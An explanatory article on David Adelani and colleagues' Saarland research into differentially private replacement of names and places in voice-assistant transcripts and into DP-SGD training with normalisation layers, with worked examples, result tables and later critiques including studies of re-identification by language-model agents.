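# David Ifeoluwa Adelani's doctoral research on private text and differential privacy

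## What did Adelani study at Saarland, and what does differential privacy promise?

David Ifeoluwa Adelani is a computer scientist from Abeokuta, Nigeria, who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. According to Mila's *David Ifeoluwa Adelani* page, Adelani is an assistant professor at McGill University in Canada and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute, and focuses on languages with few digital resources. Adelani began working on these languages during a doctorate at Saarland University in Germany. During those years, Adelani and three colleagues there also studied how to collect people's words and train software on them without compromising those people's privacy.

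Adelani's curriculum vitae lists doctoral studies from 2015 and a post as PhD researcher in Saarland's Spoken Language Systems Group from January 2019 to June 2023. Dietrich Klakow supervised the doctorate, and the EU-funded research project COMPRISE supported it. Adelani had already worked on security in a bachelor's thesis about protecting electronic votes with encryption. Adelani defended the doctoral dissertation, *Natural Language Processing for African Languages* (2022), on 27 June 2023. It does not include the privacy papers.

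### Voice assistants and the COMPRISE project

A voice assistant first turns sound into words and then tries to identify what the speaker wants. Developers train both steps on examples labeled with the right answer. For speech recognition, that answer is a transcript, which someone has to type while listening to the recording. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had staff transcribing Alexa users' recordings, and in July the Flemish outlet VRT reported the same of Google.

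The practice was legal, and company rules limited what the listeners could do. In AIhub's *Working towards the next generation of voice interaction interfaces* (2020), the COMPRISE team explained why users still objected. Few users had known about the practice. A recording may include private details in a command or another person talking in the background. Sometimes the device wrongly detects its wake-up word and records a conversation not meant for it.

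COMPRISE, short for "Cost-effective, Multilingual, Privacy-driven voice-enabled Services", ran from December 2018 to November 2021 with €3.2 million, according to the project profile in the European Language Grid's *META-FORUM 2022* (2022). Inria, the French computing research institute, coordinated six partners, including Saarland University. According to the project description on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the standard method of storing users' voices in the cloud and labelling them by hand "raises critical privacy concerns" and concentrates data in a few large companies. Saarland University's *COMPRISE* page describes a plan to filter out the parts of the data that threaten privacy before anything reaches the cloud.

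Campbell, Kleinbauer and colleagues, who worked on the project, describe the finished tools. The user's own device or a trusted personal server does all processing of the raw data and uploads only the altered version. A "Voice Transformer" makes the recording sound like a different, randomly chosen speaker. The recording still contains the same words, which may include a name and an address, so a "Text Transformer" replaces names, places and organisations in the transcript. Campbell and colleagues cite Adelani's work for this second tool.

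### Two papers, two questions

Adelani, Ali Davody, Thomas Kleinbauer and Klakow wrote *Privacy Guarantees for De-identifying Text Transformations* (2020) for the speech-technology conference Interspeech. De-identification, which means removing or replacing whatever in a text reveals whom it concerns, was already common practice for patient records. Earlier researchers had also measured how well software learns from de-identified transcripts, but without any formal guarantee of privacy. Adelani and colleagues asked how much privacy replacing sensitive words provides, and whether the resulting text is still good for training.

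The same four people, now with Davody as first author, posted a second paper in June 2020. In December 2021 they substantially changed its contents and retitled it *On the effect of normalization layers on Differentially Private training* (Davody, Adelani and colleagues, 2020). The paper concerns trained networks, from which an attacker may be able to reconstruct sensitive training data. One known defence adds random noise during training, which reduces accuracy. Davody and colleagues asked whether changing the network's design could recover some of that accuracy. COMPRISE funded both papers.

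A case from South Korea shows why a developer might need both kinds of protection. In the introductory chapter *Differential Privacy*, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) describe how Scatter Lab trained a chatbot on users' private messages after trying to remove identifying information. The chatbot still reproduced memorised conversations, including private details, when people talked to it.

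Both papers weigh privacy against utility, which is how well the data or the model still serves its purpose after the protection. One of the test tasks in the Interspeech paper is named entity recognition (NER), which finds and labels names, places, organisations, dates and similar expressions in text. It is usually scored by the F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of the true entities that the system finds). NER is also useful here for finding private information, because the expressions it finds are largely the ones that Adelani and colleagues treat as private: the speakers' identities, organisations, locations, dates and times.

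### The definition

Deleting names from a dataset has often failed to protect the people in it. In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency released health data on state employees after removing names, addresses and social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, spent $20 to compare the data with Cambridge's voter roll. Six people in Cambridge had Governor William Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in Weld's zip code, so Sweeney could identify the governor's medical records. Fioretto and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a formal guarantee, since nobody had specified which attacks the release had to withstand.

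Differential privacy is an attempt to specify this without listing attacks at all. Its founding paper appeared in 2006, and Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, give the revised text. The idea is to put randomness into whatever one does with the data, and then to limit how far the result can depend on any single record. Both Saarland papers use a slightly later form with two parameters. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible outputs,

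Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

M can be any procedure that takes in data and produces an output, such as a count, an altered text or a trained network. D₁ and D₂ are neighbouring datasets, meaning they differ in one data point. S is any set of outputs an attacker might care about, such as "every count above 100". Pr is probability, which here comes only from M's own random choices. The number e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) allows a small amount beyond that limit. Since the inequality must hold for every pair of neighbours, it also holds with D₁ and D₂ swapped, so neither dataset can make any output much more likely than the other does.

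Suppose an attacker knows everything except which of two neighbouring datasets went into M, and thinks each equally likely. If δ is zero, seeing the output can shift the odds by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, the attacker's confidence can rise from 50% to about 52.5%. At ε = 1 it can reach 73%, and at ε = 5 more than 99%. Smaller values of ε mean stronger privacy, but usually less accurate results.

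Both Saarland papers explain δ as the chance that the ε limit fails. This is a good working reading, though it describes a slightly stronger condition than the inequality. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a procedure publishes each person's complete, unaltered record with a probability of 0.001. Adding or removing one person changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.001, so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. Yet in a dataset of 10,000 people, it exposes about ten of them each time it runs. Dwork and colleagues therefore want δ to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

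Even under a strict guarantee, a study can reveal things about a person. In the standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) give the example of a smoker whose insurer may raise the premium after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. They do not count this as a breach of privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker's record. The data holder promises only that taking part will make almost no difference. Within that limit the promise is unusually robust, since it holds however much computing power an attacker has and whatever other information the attacker has or later obtains, including a voter roll like the one Sweeney used.

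### What counts as one data point

The inequality compares neighbouring datasets, so its meaning depends on what counts as a "data point". Dwork and colleagues treat differential privacy as a family of definitions, one for each way of measuring the distance between datasets. Part of the choice is technical. Some authors call two datasets neighbours if one has an extra record, others if a single record has different contents. Replacing a record amounts to one removal and one addition, so a guarantee of ε under the first convention gives at worst 2ε under the second.

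The size of the unit matters far more, because the same ε can cover anything from one word to all of a person's data. In the founding work, each record holds one person's data, and the guarantee covers everything about that person in the dataset. Davody and colleagues take one training example as the unit. If each person supplied exactly one example, the guarantee is the same, but if someone supplied fifty, the stated ε covers only one of them. Adelani and colleagues use a single word as the unit. Two collections of text are neighbours if, for instance, they differ only in one place, where one has "Frankfurt" and the other "Rome". A small ε then means that an attacker who reads the released text can hardly tell which of the two words was there originally. The attacker may still be able to tell who was speaking, because the text contains many of the speaker's words.

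### Randomised response

The oldest method that meets the definition predates it by four decades. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to survey people about things they would rather not admit. In the version common in textbooks, each respondent flips a coin out of the interviewer's sight. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, regardless of the truth.

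Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 1/2 (first coin tails) plus 1/4 (both coins heads), or 3/4. Someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" only when both coins come up heads, which has probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and by the same reasoning it is also 3 for the answer "no". The ratio therefore never exceeds e^ε if ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and no δ is needed. Ligett's lecture slides, *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (2016), reproduce this proof from Dwork and Roth.

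A "yes" is now weak evidence that the respondent has done the thing in question. If 30% of people have done it, an interviewer should put the chance that a respondent has done it at about 56% after a "yes" and 12.5% after a "no". The survey can still estimate the overall rate. Among 1,000 respondents, of whom 300 have done it, the interviewer can expect 225 "yes" answers from those 300 and 175 from the other 700, for a total of 400. Anyone who knows the rules can recover the 30% by doubling the 40% share of "yes" answers and subtracting 50 percentage points.

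Randomised response makes the count less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the estimate will typically be off by about 27 people. A trusted data holder who knew the true answers could count them and add noise only to the total, and for the same ε the typical error would be little more than one person. Randomised response needs no such data holder, since the true answers never leave the respondents. The coin can also be unfair. Dwork and colleagues state the method for any ε, in which each person gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 3/4 when ε = ln 3. Adelani and colleagues describe their replacement algorithm as a variant of randomised response, with words in place of yes-or-no answers.

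### From one item to many

Suppose the interviewer asks five questions instead of one, and the respondent flips fresh coins for each. Each answer is as deniable as before, but the five together are less deniable, because someone whose true answers are all "yes" is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 times as likely to say "yes" five times as someone whose true answers are all "no".

A guarantee of ε for one changed item becomes kε for k changed items. Dwork and colleagues prove this by moving between two datasets that differ in k places one item at a time, so that each dataset along the way is a neighbour of the one before. Each step can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^ε, so k steps can multiply it by at most e^(kε). If the inequality includes a δ, that allowance also grows, by more than a factor of k, because every later step multiplies the δ from the steps before it.

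This rule has severe consequences for text. Suppose a collection of transcripts has a guarantee of ε = 1 for each private word, and one user's recordings contain twenty such words. The guarantee for those twenty words together is ε = 20, which allows an output to be about 485 million times as likely under one version of the transcripts as under another. That offers no practical protection. To bring the figure for all twenty words down to 1, the data holder would need ε = 0.05 for each word. In Warner's survey, that would mean respondents gave their true answer only about 51% of the time.

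## How private is a text whose names and places have been replaced, and is it still useful?

Deleting sensitive words can change what a text means. Adelani and colleagues give a medical example in which drug names count as private. If "warfarin" is deleted from "Besides warfarin, the patient is not taking any medication", the sentence means that the patient takes no medication. Blacking the word out avoids the false statement, but a heavily blacked-out text can be useless. The Interspeech paper compares several replacements for sensitive words and works out how much privacy each provides.

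### The algorithm and its guarantee

For each private token, meaning a word or expression that counts as sensitive, the algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than p, the replacement probability, the algorithm replaces the token with one drawn from a distribution π, the replacement policy. The chance of drawing a particular token t is π(t). If the number is higher than p, the original token stays.

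The guarantee requires a policy that ignores the original word, so "London" must be as likely to replace "Rome" as to replace "Frankfurt". Under this condition, Adelani and colleagues prove that the algorithm is differentially private with δ = 0 and

ε = max over t of log[(1 − p + pπ(t)) / (pπ(t))]

The proof compares two datasets that differ in one position, where one has the token t₁ and the other has t₂. An attacker sees some token t at that position in the output.

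- If t is neither t₁ nor t₂, the algorithm must have replaced the original. This has probability pπ(t) for both datasets, so the ratio is 1 and the attacker learns nothing about which dataset went in.
- If t is t₁, the first dataset could have produced it in two ways. The algorithm may have kept the original, with probability 1 − p, or replaced it and happened to draw the same token again, with probability pπ(t₁). The second dataset could have produced it only by replacement, with probability pπ(t₁). The ratio is (1 − p + pπ(t₁)) / (pπ(t₁)).
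- If t is t₂, the datasets trade places, and the same expression appears upside down with t₂ in it.

The definition must hold with the datasets in either order, so the largest ratio over all private tokens determines ε. The rarest token has the largest ratio, because a rare word in the output is unlikely to be a substitute.

With 1,000 equally likely names and p = 0.9, the ratio is about 112 and ε is about 4.7. An attacker who considers all 1,000 names equally likely and sees "Miller" should put the chance that Miller is the original at about 10%, up from 0.1%. If the attacker had already narrowed the options to Miller and one other name, the chance would rise from 50% to 99%. To reduce ε to 1, p would have to be above 0.998. At p = 1, ε is 0 because the output no longer depends on the original token.

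Adelani and colleagues report ε = 6.75 for p = 0.9 in their experiments, which by the formula means the rarest token had a π of about 1 in 7,700. They interpret ε as a measure of how certain an attacker can be that a sentence in the output was in the source text. This assumes that all original tokens are equally likely beforehand. They acknowledge that context might help an attacker but leave it out of the analysis.

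### Five replacement strategies

The paper illustrates the strategies with a sentence telling Mister Miller when a flight leaves. Only the private tokens change:

| Strategy | Person | Organisation | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | Miller | Lufthansa | Frankfurt Airport | Rome | six pm |
| Redact | █████ | █████ | █████ | █████ | █████ |
| Typed placeholder | PER | ORG | LOC | LOC | TIME |
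| Named placeholder | Smith | SAP | London | London | afternoon |
| Word by word | John | BOSCH | New Boston | Berlin | eleven morning |
| Full entity | John | BOSCH | New York | Berlin | twelve pm |

Named placeholders replace everything in a category with the same example, so every place becomes London. Word-by-word replacement draws a substitute for each word of an expression separately, which explains oddities such as "eleven morning". Full-entity replacement draws a whole expression at once. The text would be more coherent if each person kept the same false name throughout, but then the substitute would depend on the original, and the lemma would not apply.

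### How well models learned from the altered text

To measure utility, Adelani and colleagues applied each strategy to training data and fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, on the result. They tested the models on unaltered sentences, since a deployed system has to understand real names, and averaged the scores over ten runs. For the main comparison, they used the datasets' annotations to find private tokens and replaced all of them, so p = 1 and ε = 0.

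The six datasets cover three tasks. The named entity recognition dataset is VerbMobil, a collection of phone calls in which two people arrange a business meeting. Three datasets are for intent detection, which means working out what a user wants. They contain flight enquiries (ATIS), requests such as booking a restaurant or playing music (SNIPS), and requests about alarms, reminders and the weather (en-TOD, from Facebook). Two Microsoft datasets of restaurant and taxi bookings are for dialogue act classification, which labels the function of an utterance, such as making a request. The scores below are percentages, F1 for VerbMobil and accuracy for the rest.

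| Strategy | VerbMobil | ATIS | SNIPS | en-TOD | Restaurant | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 88.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 99.4 | 78.9 | 90.0 |
| Redact | 0.2 | 94.8 | 89.7 | 97.4 | 75.9 | 88.1 |
| Typed placeholder | 0.0 | 95.7 | 54.1 | 97.2 | 76.5 | 87.9 |
| Named placeholder | 13.5 | 95.9 | 76.2 | 98.2 | 77.3 | 89.3 |
| Word by word | 72.6 | 98.6 | 97.5 | 99.2 | 78.4 | 89.9 |
| Full entity | 85.9 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 99.2 | 78.5 | 89.9 |

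Redaction and typed placeholders make named entity recognition almost impossible to learn. In the redacted training data, every entity is a black block, so the model learns to label black blocks as entities. It then finds almost no entities in the test sentences, which contain no blocks. Named placeholders work slightly better because they are real names, but a model that has seen only one place name learns little about places in general.

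Intent detection and dialogue act classification are less affected, since words like "book" and "play" remain in the training data. The exception is SNIPS, where typed placeholders cut accuracy almost in half, while redaction, which gives the model less information, lowers it by only about eight points. Adelani and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a category label can reveal the intent in SNIPS, so a model may learn to rely on labels that are missing from real sentences.

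Word-by-word replacement lowers the VerbMobil score by almost 16 points. The drop is largest for times, dates and organisations because they often consist of several words. Full-entity replacement keeps these expressions intact and lowers the score by only 2.4 points. On the other tasks, both methods score within about half a point of the results on the original data.

Adelani and colleagues also tested whether giving up some privacy would improve results. On VerbMobil, lowering p, the share of private words replaced, to 0.9 raised the F1-score by around 4 points for word-by-word replacement and around 60 points for redaction. But neither method reached the 85.9 that full-entity replacement achieved with every private word replaced. At least on this task, choosing better substitutes helped more than leaving a tenth of the private words in place.

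### Where the guarantee falls short

Formal guarantees for altered text are easy to get wrong. *When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) proves that ADePT, a text-rewriting system presented as differentially private, is not. The lemma of Adelani and colleagues is correct under its stated condition, but their experiments do not always meet that condition. The problems described next, with redaction, categories, word frequencies and repeated names, are inferences from their paper's formulas and do not come from a published critique.

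The clearest case is redaction, which only inserts a block, so π is zero for every real name. If p is below 1, the formula then divides by zero and ε is infinite, because any name still visible must be the original. The figure of 6.75 can therefore describe only word-by-word replacement. One could instead describe redaction at p = 0.9 with ε = 0 and δ = 0.1, but publishing each person's full record with a probability of one in ten would give the same kind of guarantee. The 60-point gain comes from showing the model a tenth of the real names. Named placeholders have the same weakness, since any place name other than the placeholder, London, must be real.

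Word-by-word replacement departs less from the lemma. The lemma assumes one distribution for all private tokens, but in the experiments a place always becomes another place and a date another date. The output therefore reveals the category of each original word, and the guarantee covers only changes within a category. The output also reveals how many words each expression had. Revealing categories and word counts probably does little harm in most conversations.

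The source of the substitutes matters more. Adelani and colleagues took the frequencies in π from the corpus. Even at p = 1, an unusual surname that occurs once in the corpus has about a 63% chance of appearing in the output as a substitute for another name. A surname that isn't in the corpus can't appear at all, so anyone who sees the unusual surname knows that somebody mentioned it, though not in which conversation. Adelani and colleagues also describe drawing substitutes from an external source, which would prevent this leak.

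People whose names come up often also get less protection, because ε adds up across mentions. If a transcript mentions someone twenty times, again with 1,000 equally likely names and p = 0.9, ε grows from 4.7 for one mention to about 94 for all twenty. The algorithm has a 61% chance of leaving the real name in place at least twice. Two of the random substitutes match in only about one such transcript in seven, so a name that appears twice is probably the real one. At p = 1 this problem disappears, because ε is zero for every mention.

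Automatic detectors rarely find every sensitive token, which p = 1 requires. Adelani and colleagues treat a detector's recall as an upper limit on p, so a recall of 0.8 would leave an expected 20% of the sensitive tokens in place. But the proof requires each token to be replaced independently at random, and detectors tend to miss the same kinds of words every time, so p is effectively zero for those words whatever the average recall.

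Detectors can miss some kinds of identifier in hospital records far more often than others. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. They ran TiDE, a system from Stanford, without the list of known patient identifiers it normally uses. It found 75.9% of the identifiers overall, including every medical record number but only 15.7% of the identifiers in a miscellaneous category. The best language model found far more, but 61 of its 211 misses were local terms, mostly building names and abbreviations such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital.

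Human annotators had overlooked such terms too. The language models removed 414 items that were missing from the reference annotations. An expert reviewed 49 of them and confirmed that all were identifying. Recall measured against incomplete annotations can therefore be too high.

Even if the system detects every name and place, it leaves the rest of the text unchanged. If a sentence mentions "the first person to win two Nobel Prizes", replacing the name Marie Curie next to it does not hide her identity. This limits the value of the privacy guarantee but does not violate differential privacy as the paper applies it, because both neighbouring datasets contain the same surrounding words. *How to Keep Text Private?* (Sousa and Kern, 2022), a review of privacy methods for language processing, makes a similar point about place names that appear near a description of the place.

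Gusain and Leith (2024), in *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text*, criticise the Interspeech paper for ignoring context. They add that it includes no test against attacks, and that it remains unclear what differential privacy means for redacted text. In their experiments, they masked random informative words and had an attacker guess a text's category, such as its topic or whether a review was positive. They had to mask around 80% of those words before the guesses were no better than chance. A category is much broader than a name, so these experiments do not measure how often an attacker could recover a name.

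### Adding noise to word vectors

An alternative from the same period needs no detector, because it treats every word as potentially revealing. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues, 2019) starts from a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector), with related words close together. The method adds random noise to a word's vector and outputs the word nearest to the result. With moderate noise, "hockey" might become "lacrosse" or "goaltender".

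The guarantee weakens as the distance between words grows. For two possible originals x and x′, the ratio between the probabilities of any output is at most e^(ε × d(x, x′)), where d is the distance between their vectors. This makes similar words hard to tell apart, but may not do the same for very different words. In the lemma of Adelani and colleagues, the same ε limits the ratio for every pair of private tokens, regardless of distance. Because distances vary between embeddings, Feyisetan and colleagues warn that their ε is not comparable with the usual one.

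Training on the altered text reduced performance by less than 2% in classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Question answering was more sensitive to the noise. They also ran an attack in which an auditing program tried to determine whether a person's search queries had been part of a model's training data. The Interspeech paper does not include an attack. The program succeeded every time with the original queries and with queries scrambled by two older methods. With the new method, it did no better than chance at ε = 23, but at ε = 52 it could again tell almost perfectly whose queries had been used.

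This approach also gives weaker privacy for longer texts. Feyisetan and colleagues assume that each user contributes one word, and the permitted ratio grows with every further word that differs. Altering every word can also make the text unusable. In *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (Lison and Anderson, 2025), a later differentially private rewriting method with ε = 10 removed almost every phrase that could lead back to the original court judgment, but the output was no longer fluent and bore little relation to the original meaning. Leaving the ordinary words unchanged has clear advantages for training a voice assistant to recognise dates and places.

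### Identifying people in de-identified text

Recovering a replaced word is usually difficult. In a trial in *SurrogateShield* (2026), a prompted Claude model tried to recover the original details from messages containing substitutes and failed in all 100 queries. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) had a small language model guess masked expressions in 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. With general background documents, the model guessed about 15% of the expressions exactly, but only about 7% of direct identifiers such as names. When it could search the original judgments, it got 57% right.

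However, an attacker may not need the original word, because enough other details can identify a person. *A False Sense of Privacy* finds that harmless-looking details in medical records and chatbot conversations, such as a mention of someone's speech patterns, can reveal the person's age or history of substance use.

Language models have made this search cheap. In 2020 Adelani and colleagues discounted an earlier attack on de-identified text because the attacker would have to annotate private tokens, which was slow and costly. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues gave AI agents web access and profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News. The agents correctly identified 226 users, at $1 to $4 per profile, and 90% of the names they gave were right. But these users had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages, which suggests that they were not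 trying to hide. The researchers removed direct identifiers such as web addresses and usernames from the profiles but kept institutions, which the Saarland method would have replaced.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) provides a closer test of name replacement. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people and removed all personal names. They tried several further protections on 143 interviews and measured how often 12 configurations of AI models, most of them with web search, could still identify the person. Without further protection, the configurations succeeded 75.1% of the time on average. Masking the remaining named entities reduced this only to 62.0%, and at least one configuration still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. The clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a time span.

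Substituting plausible but false details worked much better, bringing the average down to 34.2%. This fits Adelani and colleagues' preference for realistic substitutes, but the comparison is imperfect because Wen and Li used a list of true facts about each person to decide what to change, and they changed more than names and places. When they instead trained a model to find revealing passages and redacted those, the average was almost the same, at 35.1%, so choosing the right passages may matter more than what replaces them.

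False details also have drawbacks. Several models labelled the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) warns that a privacy score may also count misdirection as removal of information. An attacker who settles on the wrong person can harm someone unconnected to the text.

These success rates do not apply to everyone. The people behind the AgentDoxx interviews had all described themselves publicly on Reddit, and Wen and Li drew their 143 interviews from those that at least one configuration had already solved. Across all 822 interviews, the best models identified about 48% of the people. Three models could name 15% to 28% of the people without web search, from what they had learned in training. Ochs and Habernal (2026), in *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information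 Removal Techniques*, suspect that the literature largely overestimates the success of attacks on text with personal information removed. A short request for a taxi contains far less biographical detail than an interview about someone's career.

An attacker who holds the original documents has a much easier task, because they can match unchanged phrases to their source. In the collection of almost 14,000 court judgments that Lison and Anderson used, 93% of the distinct eight-word sequences occurred in only one document. They had a language model reword the rare phrases, which removed around 99.8% of these links to the originals. But the reworded judgments kept their meaning, so a comparison by meaning still usually ranked the original first. To prevent that by redaction, they had to black out about half of the words, which left the judgments barely readable.

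## Can a neural network be trained privately without losing accuracy?

A network trained on de-identified text may still memorise any text that was not replaced. To protect whole training examples, Davody and colleagues started from differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues set out in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016).

### How DP-SGD works

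A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the output is for each example. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, and repeats with another batch. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and leave a detectable trace in the weights.

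DP-SGD changes each step as follows:

1. Draw a random batch by including each of the N training examples with probability q = L/N, so that a batch has L examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
3. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a chosen limit C shrinks to length C but keeps its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
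5. Divide by L and move the weights in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η.

Clipping limits the sensitivity, which is the most that one example can change the sum. Adding or removing an example adds or removes one clipped gradient, so the sum changes by at most C. If every batch has the same size, one example must replace another, so the limit becomes 2C, as van Dijk and Nguyen (2023) explain in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy*.

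The overall privacy guarantee weakens with each training step because each step uses the private data again. Abadi and colleagues track this with a "moments accountant", which follows the distribution of the privacy loss and gives a much tighter bound on the total than earlier theorems. With q = 1%, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, the accountant gives ε = 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34.

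These figures assume the random sampling in the first step. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) write that most implementations instead shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches, but still report the ε for random sampling. The provable guarantee for shuffling is weaker.

### Why accuracy falls

Clipping each example's gradient to a limit C distorts the average gradient. Raising C reduces the distortion but requires more noise, and the noise affects every weight. In a network with 60,000 weights, a small network by current standards, the noise vector at σ = 4 is about 980C long, while the clipped gradients of 600 examples add up to at most 600C. Training can still work because the gradients tend to point the same way from step to step, while the noise takes a new random direction each time and partly cancels out.

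More steps would help the noise cancel, but they also weaken the privacy guarantee. For a fixed ε, the noise per step has to grow with the square root of the number of steps, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent*. Slow learning is therefore a bigger problem in private training than in ordinary training.

Abadi and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on two standard image collections. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.3% without privacy to 97% at ε = 8 and 90% at ε = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, it fell from about 80% to 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2. For CIFAR-10, they first trained part of the network on a similar collection, CIFAR-100, which they treated as public.

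Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable under the standard definition, which assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update. Ertan and van Dijk prove that for one pass through the data in M steps, the noise level σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M) to rule out a substantial leak. For 10,000 steps, the threshold is about 0.23. Below it, an attacker could tell whether an example was in the data with false positive and false negative rates both at 27% or lower, compared with 50% for guessing. In their experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy considerably.

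### Normalisation and noisy weights

Davody and colleagues looked for network designs that tolerate noise better. They focused on normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then usually apply a learned adjustment. Batch normalisation calculates the mean and variance across all examples in a batch. Layer normalisation calculates them from a single example. Group normalisation also uses a single example, but splits its values into groups and normalises each group separately.

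Davody and colleagues argue that networks with batch normalisation tolerate noisy weights because the weights can grow until noise of a fixed size is small in comparison, without changing what the network computes. For example, multiplying all the weights leading into a batch normalisation layer by ten makes the values that reach the layer ten times as large, but their mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor, so the layer's output stays the same.

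They tested this on MNIST with LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, by adding noise to its weights during training. At a noise level of 1, the plain network failed to converge, while the version with batch normalisation was 99.24% accurate, about the same as without noise.

The noise slowed training. One likely reason is that when the weights of a normalised layer become ten times larger, their gradients become ten times smaller. With DP-SGD, the extra steps would weaken the privacy guarantee, so this test alone cannot show how accurate a normalised network would be at a given ε.

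### The first version: SI-DPSGD

In the version of June 2020, Davody and colleagues also proposed a new training method, scale-invariant DP-SGD (SI-DPSGD). It keeps two sets of weights: the mean weights μ, and the sampled weights θ, which the network uses to compute its outputs and gradients. If g is the average clipped gradient at step t and r is fresh noise with standard deviation σC, the two methods update the weights like this:

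| Method | Update |
|---|---|
| DP-SGD | θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηg + (η/L)r |
| SI-DPSGD | μₜ₊₁ = μₜ − ηg, then θₜ₊₁ = μₜ₊₁ + (η/L)r |

DP-SGD starts each step from the previous step's noisy weights, so the noise accumulates. After T steps, its standard deviation is √T times that of a single step. SI-DPSGD instead starts each step from the mean weights, which accumulate gradients without added noise, so the sampled weights contain directly added noise from at most one step.

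On CIFAR-10, a network trained from scratch reportedly reached 92.70% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 94.00% without privacy. Six years later, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) still gives 56.4% as the best DP-SGD result for a large network trained from scratch at that ε.

Davody and colleagues first argue that a single training step has the same privacy guarantee as a step of DP-SGD. If training runs on two neighbouring datasets start the step with the same mean weights, their new mean weights differ by at most ηC/L. The noise has a standard deviation of σ times that amount, as in DP-SGD. The researchers then use the moments accountant to cover all the steps. They add that the mean weights must stay secret, because they contain no noise.

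This argument fails after the first step. The accountant's proof allows each step to depend on earlier outputs only if those outputs are already noisy enough to publish, as they are in DP-SGD. In SI-DPSGD, each step depends on the secret mean weights, which may already differ between the two datasets. Keeping these weights secret does not solve the problem, because the final model is the mean weights plus noise from a single step.

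The following worst case, calculated from the update rules rather than taken from a published critique, shows how large the gap can be. In the setting above, with 10,000 steps, q = 1% and σ = 4, each example takes part in about 100 steps. If one example's clipped gradient always has length C and points the same way, and the other gradients are unaffected by it, that example moves the final weights by about 100ηC/L.

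With DP-SGD, the accumulated noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 4 × √10,000 = 400. The example's effect is a quarter of that, so it is hard to detect. With SI-DPSGD, the standard deviation is 4, and the effect is 25 times as large. An attacker choosing between the two datasets would almost always be right, yet the accountant computes ε = 1.26 for both methods. The ε values in the first version are therefore not valid guarantees, and its accuracy figures do not show what private training can achieve.

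More noise at the end of training could in principle repair the method, but the amount needed would ruin the model. Abadi and colleagues had considered adding noise only to the final weights. There is usually no tight limit on how much one example can affect those weights, so the noise would have to cover the worst case.

### The second version: public images in every batch

The December 2021 version drops SI-DPSGD and combines normalisation with ordinary DP-SGD. Batch normalisation then causes a problem at test time, when there may be only one input and no batch. Networks normally store running averages of the means and variances from training, but these come from private data, so they would need their own noise before release.

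Davody and colleagues avoid storing the mean and variance by adding 128 public images to each training batch and the same images to each test input. The public images affect these statistics but not the loss. They come from a collection similar to the training data, such as images of handwritten Japanese characters for MNIST.

On MNIST at ε = 0.05, LeNet-5 reached 78.96% accuracy without normalisation, 75.76% with layer normalisation and 88.15% with batch normalisation. The first version reported 99.12% for SI-DPSGD with batch normalisation at the same ε.

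The lower score for layer normalisation contradicts the paper's claim that normalisation consistently improves results. It may be an exception. The table in the first version has the same two DP-SGD figures for ε = 0.05, but shows that layer normalisation helped at all six other finite values of ε.

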